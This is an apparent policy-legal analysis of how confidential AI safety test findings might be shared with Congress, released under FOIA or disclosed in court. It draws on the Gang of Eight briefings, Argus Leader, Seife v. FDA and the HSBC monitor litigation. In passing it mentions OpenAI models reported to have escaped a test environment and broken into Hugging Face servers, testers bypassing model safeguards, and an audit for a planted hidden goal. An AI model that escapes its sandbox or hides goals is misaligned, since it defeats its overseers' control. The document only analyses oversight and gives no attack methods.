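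The administration told nobody in Congress about the Maduro raid in advance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators this was because the raid depended on several conditions coming together at an exact moment and because he wanted to prevent leaks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*. The first reason is a good one, since members would have had to keep the secret for days or weeks while soldiers' lives depended on it. The second is weaker, because word had already spread beyond the government. Newsday reported that Rubio also thanked news organizations that had learned of the raid beforehand and kept quiet.

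The administration could give notice when it wanted to. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Rubio briefed the eight for an hour a few days before new strikes on Iran, then reached seven of them by phone the night before the strikes. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran* reported that Democrats who attended briefings on the war still complained that they were given little detail.

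Officials have also chosen their audience by party. In October 2025 they explained the legal basis for strikes on alleged drug boats to a group of Republican senators and left out every Democrat, including Senator Mark Warner, who is one of the eight. A White House spokeswoman responded that the Pentagon had held nine bipartisan briefings on the strikes, but did not say why Democrats were left out of this one (Roll Call, *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing*, 2025). Mike Rounds, a Republican who attended, said he would have preferred to do it differently.

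A whistleblower dispute is closer to what might happen with an AI finding, because it concerned a document. In May 2025 someone in the government filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. The complaint reached the eight in February 2026. According to Klepper's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* (2026), her office said the complaint contained so much classified detail that it needed a long legal and security review. The eight read a heavily redacted copy and had to hand it back. When members asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office cited executive privilege and refused to supply an unredacted version. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) calls that claim of privilege unprecedented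 for such a report.

The two Republican committee chairs rejected the complaint, and one of them, Tom Cotton, cited an inspector general's earlier conclusion that it did not appear credible. Warner and Himes kept asking questions. The two sides might have disagreed anyway, but without the report neither could check the complaint against its source.

### Closed briefings on AI

Members of Congress heard a lot about AI behind closed doors in 2026, mostly from companies and outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which in April also watched a demonstration of how models with their safeguards defeated could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Axios reported that Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" and that Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen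 Huang were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues of both parties to a private session on September 16 with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

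Information about the government's own testing was harder to get. On September 14, *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, wanted officials to explain to all senators how they test frontier models. No date had been set for the briefing. Schumer is one of the eight, so either he had not received a satisfactory account or he thought eight people were too few. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still asking in October about industry's influence on the unpublished testing framework.

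Intelligence committee members have good reason to want spy agencies involved. In May, while the administration was debating whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should oversee model tests, Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, though he wanted Commerce to have a role too (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*). At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, former officials argued that the agencies should do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies (Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026)). Both arguments are sound, but neither helps a legislator judge the quality of the NSA's tests.

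### What eight generalists could do with a technical finding

Suppose the NSA tells the eight that testers got past an unreleased model's safeguard against helping with cyberattacks, and that the developer has since fixed the flaw. The eight could ask when the agency told the developer, who else knows, and whether anyone in the government used the bypass before it was fixed. They could press the president to delay a government contract or threaten to cut the agency's budget. These powers are useful and require no technical training.

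The members could not tell whether the fix works, because a new filter might block the exact requests in the report but miss a reworded version. They also could not judge a reassuring result, since a model can appear safe because the testers had too little time or did not know how to draw out its abilities. A live demonstration like the one in April makes a danger easy to grasp, but the presenter chooses what to show. An agency that wanted to play down a problem could show the fixed model refusing a request.

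The eight members would also struggle to act on their doubts. The customary terms of these briefings might bar them from taking notes or raising the matter with colleagues. The Constitution protects a member who reads the finding into a hearing record, but doing so might expose a working attack.

Congress would improve AI briefings by extending the 2010 rules to them. Written reasons and a list of recipients would give later investigators a record to check. The 180-day period is too long, because a company may fix a flaw within days, which removes most of the reason for secrecy. Congress could require the agency to inform the full committees as soon as the fix has passed a retest, or after 30 days if there is still no fix.

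### Adding people who can check

The smallest change would be to let each party's four members bring one cleared engineer between them. Two more people would know the secret, and the list of recipients would name them. The engineers could read the transcripts, ask how hard the testers had tried and request another test. The Congressional Research Service cites accounts of earlier briefings that one or two senior aides attended with the committee leaders. Admitting engineers would answer most of Rockefeller's objection with little loss of secrecy, provided that Congress could hire people good enough to question the NSA's engineers.

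Telling the full intelligence committees would spread the finding much further, since the House committee alone had 27 members in June 2025. More members would ask more questions and make it harder for officials to brief only their friends, but most of them would also be generalists, so the committees would still need the engineers. Their remit is also a poor fit because they oversee the spy agencies, while other committees oversee Commerce and would write most AI law. The full committees would be most useful for finding out whether the NSA had kept a weakness for its own operations.

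A third possibility is GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that every institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch. The concern is models that secretly favor whoever is in power, for example an AI that overlooks intelligence incriminating a particular official. The executive branch has little incentive to look for such bias, and it has a lot of influence over developers through contracts, export licenses and antitrust enforcement. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in GAO or a similarly insulated body, with legal authority to test models and report the results to Congress. In a later version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest a technical team in an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former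 science advisory body.

The claim about evaluators is too broad, because METR, Apollo Research and the British institute also test frontier models. It is much stronger if limited to US government bodies that could compel access. Private evaluators depend on the companies' permission, and the British institute doesn't work for Congress. The argument also applies to more ordinary conflicts of interest. An administration that has promoted a developer, or bought its model for the military, has a reason to play down a bad result, and all eight members would hear about that result from the administration.

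But an independent evaluator would need very sensitive access. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors searched for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. Auditors with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. A congressional body could run such tests on the developer's premises. For most other questions, GAO could review the NSA's methods and records at the agency without keeping a copy of any attack.

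## Argus Leader and public requests for company information

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for an inspection finding, and whatever one requester receives can reach everybody, whereas a Gang of Eight briefing informs only eight people. The requester might be a journalist, the victim of an attack or a rival developer. Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* cites research finding that profit-seeking requesters have crowded out journalists.

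AI developers would rely mainly on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Banks also have Exemption 8, which covers examination reports, but AI developers have no equivalent. The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 much wider in 2019 in *Argus Leader*, a case about food stamps. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far another part of the Act narrows it.

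### How a request works

The requester describes the records, and the agency normally has 20 business days to answer. Someone with an urgent need can ask for faster treatment, and the agency must decide within ten days whether to grant it. If the agency refuses or misses a deadline, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge considers the dispute afresh, and the agency must justify whatever it withheld, usually with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents.

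An agency that withholds a sensitive passage must still release the rest of the document unless the two are "inextricably intertwined", a phrase the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado quoted from earlier cases.

FOIA has nine exemptions, of which six could plausibly apply to an AI inspection:

- **Exemption 1** covers information classified to protect national defense or foreign policy.
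- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute specifically keeps secret.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and confidential or privileged.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal government memoranda that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision.
- **Exemption 6** covers information whose release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy.
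- **Exemption 7** covers some law enforcement records.

Sharing a finding within the executive branch gives requesters more places to ask for it. If an AI inspectorate sends a report to the Treasury, somebody can request the Treasury's copy, and an official there may not recognize which paragraph would help an attacker. FOIA does not apply to copies held by Congress or the courts.

### A newspaper asks about food stamps

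The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, was investigating possible fraud in the national food-stamp program. A reporter asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from the program, and the department refused, citing Exemption 4.

Courts at the time followed a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision. Under that decision, commercial information that companies had to give the government was confidential only if releasing it was likely to make such information harder for the government to obtain in future or to substantially harm the company's competitive position. The trial court and the appeals court both found that the stores would not suffer substantial competitive harm, so the newspaper won.

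In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings and dropped the harm requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential "at least" when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court decided only that the first condition is necessary, and the words "at least" leave the second open. The stores had clearly received an assurance of privacy, so the justices saw no need to decide whether information could be confidential without one. An AI developer that gives an inspector a document without receiving an assurance therefore can't be sure that Exemption 4 covers it. If courts do require an assurance, the requirement may be easy to meet. In guidance issued that October, the Justice Department told agencies to consider implicit assurances as well as explicit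 ones.

The Court also did not address whether the data came from the stores at all, given that the figures recorded the government's own payments. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* contrasts this with a 2010 case in which the news company Bloomberg sought details of emergency loans by the Federal Reserve. An appeals court ruled that the identity of each borrower and the size of each loan described the Fed's own actions, so the Fed had not obtained them from anyone. The Supreme Court did not overturn that ruling, though its silence may have weakened it.

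Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, thought the old test too strict but still wanted proof of genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that the public would otherwise lose information "for reasons no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". A month after the decision, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to restore the old test, but it failed.

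### What harm must an agency foresee?

In 2016, after the newspaper made its request, Congress added the foreseeable-harm test to FOIA. For requests made after June 30 of that year, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The *Argus Leader* decision didn't mention the test, so lower courts had to decide which interest Exemption 4 protects.

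Two trial courts disagreed in 2019 about what counts as harm from releasing company information. In a case about defense contractors, a federal court in California held that the protected interest is confidentiality itself. Under this reading, an agency can always show harm, because any release destroys confidentiality. A court in Washington, D.C., considering contracts for the border wall, required genuine harm to the economic or business interests of the company that supplied the information.

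An appeals court chose between these readings in 2022. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked for the Food and Drug Administration's records on Exondys 51, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease. The agency's reviewers had unanimously recommended against approving the drug because of flaws in the clinical studies, but a senior official had overruled them. The agency released about 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the study reports. It spent August 2017 working with the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, to add some redactions and remove others.

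In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), Judge Chin rejected the California reading because it would give the 2016 amendment no effect. Exemption 4 covers only confidential information that is commercial or financial and comes from a person, so Chin concluded that it protects the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information. The agency must foresee a specific harm to those interests, but it doesn't have to calculate the loss in dollars, a requirement Seife had proposed.

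Seife still lost because the court found that the government and Sarepta had explained in enough detail how release would hurt the company. The court also noted that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure might serve public health.

Varadarajan, a law professor, argues that the ruling could still restore some of the disclosure lost in 2019. An agency would have to show some likely commercial harm, though not necessarily substantial harm, and could no longer withhold a record merely because the company prefers to keep it private. As of early 2024, the ruling in Seife's case was the only one from a federal appeals court to have settled the question. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many FOIA cases, had decided an Exemption 4 case in 2023 without mentioning the harm test.

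Her argument is sound as a reading of the harm clause, but an agency needn't foresee any harm if another law prohibits release. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose many kinds of business information without legal authority, and courts have generally treated it as covering the same information as Exemption 4. If they are right, nearly everything within the exemption is also secret by law, and the harm test has almost no effect on it. The Yale Journal on Regulation article questions whether the two cover the same information, since Congress passed the Trade Secrets Act in its present form 18 years before FOIA and the two laws use different language. Chin's court decided the case on harm, so it didn't have to resolve this.

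Congress could use an AI inspection law to set the rules for public requests for company information. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that an agency can issue a formal rule authorizing disclosure of information covered by the Trade Secrets Act if a statute gives it the power to make that rule. The same decision let companies sue to stop an unlawful release, so AI developers would still have a remedy.

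### Embarrassing and commercial are different things

The word "commercial" also limits Exemption 4. In a 2023 case that Varadarajan discusses, a watchdog group asked for records of how the Bureau of Prisons bought pentobarbital, a drug it used in executions. The bureau withheld its suppliers' names, arguing that publicity could lose them business. The D.C. Circuit held that information is commercial only if it itself concerns the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit, and that commercial damage from public disapproval is not enough. The court sent the case back because the bureau had not shown that the names were commercial in themselves.

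Trial courts have applied similar reasoning to consumer complaints about e-cigarettes and to figures on the diversity of contractors' workforces. In 2021 a New York trial court found that a company's compliance training materials, disciplinary processes and internal analysis of misconduct were not commercial.

For AI, this could matter more than the harm test. Evidence that a manager overruled a safety warning might badly damage a developer's sales, but it reveals little about how the developer makes or sells its product. A court following these decisions could order the evidence released even if the developer had always kept it secret.

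### An inspector's file, item by item

A newspaper might request the file on an inspector who got past an unreleased model's safeguard against helping with cyberattacks. Whether each page must be released would depend largely on who supplied it.

**Training methods and security plans.** Exemption 4 would almost certainly protect the training methods the company disclosed to the agency, because developers keep such methods private and a rival could use them. The methods may also qualify as trade secrets, which the D.C. Circuit has defined to include secret, commercially valuable processes for making a product. Although a diagram of the company's network isn't a production process, the company would keep it private and could easily show that a thief might use it to steal the model. The same goes for model weights and code, if the agency held copies.

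The inspector wrote the requests that defeated the safeguard, so the agency did not obtain them from the company. The model's answers are harder to classify, because the company supplied the model but the transcripts exist only because the inspector ran a test. The company could cite the D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision about Boeing's 737 Max, which held that Exemption 4 still protects a company's information after the government puts it into its own documents. A requester could cite the Bloomberg case in response and argue that the transcripts record the agency's own work.

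Exemption 4 may therefore be least reliable for some of the most dangerous pages in the file. An agency would do better to rely on the exemption for classified information if the attack threatens national security, or on Exemption 7 if the inspectors were enforcing a law and the record meets that exemption's conditions.

An inspector's technical explanation of why the screening failed would probably mix the company's design details with the inspector's own reasoning. Exemption 4 could cover the design details, but the agency would have to release whatever it could separate from them unless another exemption applied. Inspectors can make the separation easier by putting company information in an appendix.

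The notes record that an engineer admitted knowing about the gap for weeks. The agency obtained this from a person, and the company would want it kept private, but the pentobarbital decision suggests that it isn't commercial. Exemption 6 might protect the engineer's name, but the agency would find it much harder to withhold the fact that someone at the company knew, and for how long.

A one-page finding that the safeguard is inadequate is the agency's own judgment. Exemption 5 might cover a draft or a recommendation to a superior, but it protects discussion before a decision much better than the decision itself. The dates when the agency told the company and retested the model are also records of the agency's own actions. To judge the inspectors, the public most needs the finding and the dates, which generally reveal little that an attacker could use.

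An agency might also have to grant a request that it refused months earlier. Once the company has fixed the gap and other models don't share it, the agency would struggle to foresee commercial harm from publishing the attack.

### When another secrecy law applies

This analysis could become irrelevant if the government classifies the finding, as it does with the NSA's tests of covered frontier models. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, regardless of who supplied it or whether it is commercial. The government can then keep both the attack and the inspector's conclusion secret, although Exemption 4 would hardly protect the conclusion.

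Exemption 3 can have a similar effect without classification. It requires a statute that specifically bars disclosure, but the agency need not show foreseeable harm, because the 2016 amendment expressly excludes Exemption 3 from that requirement. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose, and notes that courts have sometimes disagreed about whether a particular law qualifies.

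Agencies often claim both exemptions for the same passage. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarizes a case in which the intelligence director's office withheld parts of a letter from two senators. The office said the passages were classified and also covered by a statute protecting intelligence sources and methods. The court treated the two claims as raising essentially the same issue of whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

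An AI inspection law could itself serve as an Exemption 3 statute. A narrow version would protect working attacks, security plans and training methods, and require the agency to publish its conclusions after a set time. Making every inspection record secret would be simpler to administer, but would also hide the inspectors' mistakes.

### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The first substantial FOIA fight over the new US testing process is about its rules. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent matching requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) lists the full text of the unpublished testing framework first. The group also asked who was taking part, on what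 terms and under what legal authority.

The group asked for expedited processing because companies release new models every few weeks or months, and each release gives the government another chance to apply rules that no outsider could read. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Commerce and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite, and the science office asked the group to submit its request another way.

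Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Washington on September 1, asked a judge to order the agencies to release what they could by the end of the month and provide an index of the rest. The group said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or the thresholds for covered models. It quoted a White House official who had told reporters in August that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

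The complaint contrasted this with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The comparison is fair for the framework's rules but less persuasive for the test results, because OpenAI could choose what to reveal about its own models, while an agency holds other people's secrets.

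The science office soon produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. In a court filing on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text; the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws; documents identifying the "trusted partners" with early access to models; and records of the legal authority for both programs.

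On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies and refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The index listed 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

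| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index listed nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. ONCD also said it could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

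The case for withholding the draft order looks fairly strong, because it is a draft and the index describes it as including discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the government also identified it as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If a court accepts the exemption, the public will learn nothing from the request about the legal basis for either program.

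The government has more to explain about the framework itself. It now says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although an official implied in August that the document was unclassified. He may have spoken imprecisely, someone may have classified the document later, or only some passages may be classified. If only some are, the agency would normally have to release the rest. Exemption 5 is also hard to apply to a finished document that officials had already reviewed with companies outside the government.

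For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and it doesn't obviously cover the government's own rules for reviewing models. It is also a weak basis for long-term secrecy, because its protections lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30 when Protect Democracy sued.

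The trusted partners' names are the hardest case. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information, and who buys from a developer is more plainly commercial than who supplied a drug to a prison. But the government helps choose the partners, so the final list partly records its own decisions, as the Federal Reserve's loan records did. A judge might let the agency withhold a developer's full customer list but not the names of organizations that received early access with government approval.

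As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds. FOIA cases can outlast the usefulness of the records, as Seife's did. He made his request in December 2016 and got his appeals ruling in August 2022. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a lawsuit that long could help historians or later legislators but would not warn anyone about a dangerous model in time.

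## The HSBC monitor's report: a confidential inspection in the courts

In July 2019, BuzzFeed and one of its journalists, Jason Leopold, asked the Justice Department for an outside inspector's January 2015 report on the bank HSBC. Their FOIA suit has already lasted longer than Seife's and is still on appeal. Four courts have ruled on who may read the report, and none of it has been made public.

### One inspection for three authorities

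In December 2012 HSBC admitted to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. According to the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), about $881 million in drug money had passed through HSBC's American bank. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them while the company reforms. If the company keeps its promises, they ask the court to dismiss the charges.

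HSBC also accepted an independent monitor, Michael Cherkasky, and agreed to give him access to any records, facilities and employees he reasonably asked for. He held a similar role under orders from the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Jason Leopold, BuzzFeed Inc. v. Department of Justice* (2026), HSBC's agreement with the Justice Department about the monitor kept his reports non-public unless the department decided that disclosure would help it do its job, or the law required disclosure.

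Cherkasky's January 2015 report was more than a thousand pages long and included reviews of HSBC's operations in six countries. The American review alone drew on interviews with over 300 people. The report went to HSBC, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and the FCA.

The public got a six-page summary, which the Justice Department filed in court that April. According to the summary, HSBC was making progress, but too slowly in its corporate culture and compliance technology. Senior managers had pushed back against internal auditors, and one audit report had become more favorable to the business as a result. *The New York Times* then reported, citing "people briefed on the matter", that the full report might be more damning than the summary, according to the International Business Times' *Judge Orders HSBC To Share Secret Report On Legal Compliance*. Some of the report's contents had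 apparently reached a newspaper before any court considered releasing the report.

### Gleeson's redactions

John Gleeson, the federal judge in charge of the criminal case, had approved the settlement on condition that he could keep watching how it worked. After reading the summary, he ordered the department to file the full report. The department filed it under seal, so the court had the report but the public couldn't read it. In November 2015 Hubert Dean Moore, who had his own complaint against HSBC, wrote to the court, and Gleeson treated his letter as a request to unseal the report.

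The public has a presumptive right to read judicial documents, meaning those that are relevant to and useful in a judge's work. Gleeson (2016), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, held that the monitor's report was a judicial document. He needed it to oversee the settlement, and would need it when prosecutors asked him either to dismiss the charges or to hold a trial. If the report had shown that HSBC was still laundering money for traffickers on a large scale, he wrote, it would demean the court to sit by while the government did nothing.

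He also found that the First Amendment protected the public's access. A judge can then seal a document only after making specific findings that secrecy is essential to protect some higher interest, and can seal no more than that interest requires. The government and HSBC put forward four harms:

- **Employees might stop being open with the monitor.** Gleeson would black out anything that identified them, but would publish what they had said.
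- **Criminals might use the report as a road map.** He thought much of it too general to help a money launderer, and he cited a letter from Hong Kong's regulator saying that HSBC had fixed many of the shortcomings or was fixing them. He would still remove any description of how to exploit the bank.
- **Financial regulators might refuse to share a monitor with the Justice Department in future.** He gave this very little weight and ordered no redaction for it, because the department had chosen to resolve the matter through a criminal case in open court.
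- **Foreign regulators might feel misled and restrict the monitor's work.** He accepted this one. Five of the six country reviews would stay sealed, and he would remove country names and the material those countries had identified as confidential.

Cherkasky wanted the report kept secret, but he had sworn that it could be redacted so that its release would not harm his work. He worried that the redacted version would lose critical context. Gleeson thought readers would understand it anyway, and he put the release on hold while the parties appealed.

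### When a filed report becomes public

The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson in July 2017 without ruling on the redactions. It reasoned that courts presume prosecutors do their job properly, so unless there is some sign of misconduct, a judge has no authority to supervise how they carry out a deferred prosecution agreement. The court concluded that Gleeson should never have demanded the report, so its presence in his files did not make it a judicial document. Judge Rosemary Pooler, a panel member, wrote separately to ask Congress to give judges that supervisory authority, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* noted.

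The court had to explain why two of its own precedents did not apply. In one, an officer investigating union corruption had reported to a judge under a court-enforced settlement. In the other, consultants had reported on conditions in county jails, also under a settlement. The public had a right of access to both sets of reports because the judge in each case had a role in enforcing the settlement.

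The same distinction would apply to an AI developer that settled a case by accepting an inspector. If the settlement had a judge enforce the developer's safety promises, the inspector's reports to the judge would probably be public unless the judge found grounds to seal them, whereas they would probably stay confidential if an agency was the enforcer. The drafters may choose between a judge and an agency based on which would enforce the promises better, without noticing that the choice also affects whether the reports become public.

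### What happens when somebody sues

Inspection findings can also reach a court because a litigant wants them as evidence. Suppose the victim of a cyberattack sues an AI developer and asks for an inspector's notes, in which an engineer admits having known for weeks that a safeguard could fail. The victim's lawyers can demand the company's records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, and can subpoena the agency. The victim may be entitled to the notes even if they are exempt from FOIA, because the exemption limits what any member of the public can demand, and a litigant may be entitled to more.

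The usual compromise is a protective order. The judge allows disclosure of the documents but restricts who may read them, often to the lawyers and a few outside experts. Those readers must use the documents only for that case and return or destroy them afterwards. A judge can punish a breach as contempt of court. The public has no right to see papers that the parties merely exchange in discovery, so most of them never become public.

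That changes when a lawyer files one of them to win a ruling. The Second Circuit treats complaints and motions for judgment without a trial as judicial documents from the moment of filing, so the developer would have to persuade the judge to seal the notes. The judge could black out the working attack and leave the date of the engineer's admission visible. Trial judges have a lot of latitude. The D.C. Circuit (2026), in a case about grand jury secrecy, repeated that it reviews a decision to seal or unseal only for abuse of discretion. A company that loses can appeal before the case ends, since no later ruling could make the document secret again.

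Banks and their supervisors also have a defense that applies before any of this, the bank examination privilege. It lets a supervisor withhold its opinions, but not facts, in a civil lawsuit. In HSBC's case, it might cover an examiner's view that the bank's controls were poor, but not the date a monitoring system failed.

A judge can override the privilege after weighing how relevant the opinions are, whether other evidence could replace them, how serious the case is, what part the government played in the events, and whether disclosure would make officials write more timidly.

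AI inspectors have no privilege of their own. They could claim the general privilege for officials' discussions before a decision. Judges developed the bank privilege, and they might one day recognize a similar one for AI inspectors. Neither privilege would protect the engineer's admission, because it is a fact. The developer would have to rely on the protective order.

### Exemption 8 and the harm test

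When the Second Circuit ruled out access to the report through the courts, it noted that members of the public could still request it under FOIA. Leopold and BuzzFeed filed a request two years later and sued when the department missed its deadline. They eventually asked only for the main report and the American review, with Gleeson's redactions.

The government's main defense was Exemption 8, which covers examination reports and other reports on a bank's operations or condition, along with related material. An agency that supervises financial institutions must have written or commissioned the reports, or use them. The Justice Department is not such an agency, but the Federal Reserve is. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Leopold v. DOJ* (2022), the report qualified because Cherkasky had also written it for the Federal Reserve.

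According to the D.C. Circuit, Congress created the exemption mainly to prevent frank criticism of a bank from starting a run on it, and also to keep banks cooperating with their examiners. Courts have read the exemption very broadly. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA lists cases in which the exemption covered reports by state regulators, consumer complaints, follow-up correspondence and even records of banks that had closed. Some courts outside Washington have refused to apply it to purely factual material.

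Judge Rudolph Contreras, who heard Leopold's case, found in 2021 that the exemption applied but told the department to check line by line for anything it could release. After checking, the department concluded that every line fell within the exemption, and Contreras agreed in 2022.

The department also had to pass the foreseeable-harm test. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice*, Rogers (2024) held that this test is a separate inquiry and applies to every portion withheld. The department had made a perfunctory claim about the report as a whole and had not addressed Gleeson's view that redaction would be enough. It also could not rely on the complaint that a redacted report would lack context, because Exemption 8 doesn't protect against that. Rogers therefore sent the case back.

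The government now had to produce evidence, which was a gain for requesters because courts had earlier described Exemption 8 as giving bank reports absolute protection.

### Why redaction was not enough

The department responded with sworn statements from one of its own officials, the Federal Reserve, HSBC's lawyer and the FCA. In March 2025 Contreras still ordered the department to give him the redacted report to read in private. In January 2026 he ruled that the department could withhold everything.

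He thought the risk from criminals could justify only a few more redactions. HSBC cited, for example, a passage on the limitations of a piece of software, but Gleeson had already removed the software's name. On public confidence, the department had not explained why failings from 2015 would still alarm customers a decade later, long after the government had moved to drop the charges.

Contreras went further than Gleeson on candor. He found that blacking out names was not enough, because some passages gave people's roles or quoted their interviews and emails. Employees might also hold back out of loyalty to the bank, even if they were guaranteed anonymity. This justified withholding most findings about HSBC's weaknesses that relied on what its staff had said. But he had doubts about how much banks themselves would hold back. He cited a 1978 opinion by Judge J. Skelly Wright, who questioned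 whether examiners need secrecy when they have a "considerable arsenal of weapons" to compel cooperation. HSBC had promised to cooperate fully and could be prosecuted if it did not.

Unlike these arguments, the foreign regulators' objections covered even the dull parts of the report, such as long descriptions of how the monitor did his work. An FCA director swore that the authority had understood that the entire report would stay confidential, that it considered publication a crime under British law, and that it might refuse to give reports to overseas regulators if outsiders could get them through foreign courts. Contreras concluded that releasing any page, however harmless, would damage the foreign regulators' trust.

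His disagreement with Gleeson comes partly from the different legal tests. Under the First Amendment test, Gleeson had to keep secrecy as narrow as possible, while under FOIA a logical and plausible account of harm can be enough. Timing also mattered, because Gleeson was mainly protecting a monitor who was still at work. By 2026 that monitor's job was over, and the case for secrecy depended on future monitors, whose interests Gleeson had given almost no weight.

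The ruling kept the American part of the report from American readers because of what a foreign regulator said it "may" do. Any agency that inspects a company jointly with a foreign partner could make the same argument for withholding its whole report. I think the ruling gives too much weight to one prediction by an interested party, though the danger it describes is serious, since HSBC's parent company is British and a monitor can't assess it without British help.

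The department's own public summaries counted against this theory, because they had described some of the same findings without driving any regulator away. Contreras answered that the summaries did not reproduce the report's text. An AI inspectorate could write a separate public summary of each inspection from the start, to inform the public without releasing a page that a partner had expected to stay secret. But an agency that writes its own summary can leave out what embarrasses it, so someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general, should compare the summary with the full report.

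BuzzFeed has appealed, arguing that the redacted version would not make foreign regulators cooperate less. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a joint brief supporting the government in July. They argue that foreign regulators will share less from the start because they can't know what an American judge will redact and have no guaranteed right to be heard. They also warn that readers can combine harmless fragments with public information to work out something harmful.

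The brief is persuasive about uncertainty but overstates what regulators stood to lose. The monitor agreement between HSBC and the department had always allowed disclosure required by law, and FOIA was decades old when Cherkasky started. Contreras replied that the foreign regulators had not signed that agreement. The D.C. Circuit may have to decide whether the regulators' expectations count even if American law never fully supported them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending.

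### Should AI findings have an Exemption 8?

Whatever the D.C. Circuit decides, AI developers can't use Exemption 8 for ordinary inspection findings. Courts have extended "financial institutions" to brokers, investment advisers and debt collectors, but a company that trains AI models isn't in the business of managing money or credit. The exemption would probably cover a Federal Reserve report on a bank's use of a model, including any description of the model's weaknesses. But without a new law, the AI inspectorate's own file on the same weaknesses would have no such protection, and a requester would ask for that file instead.

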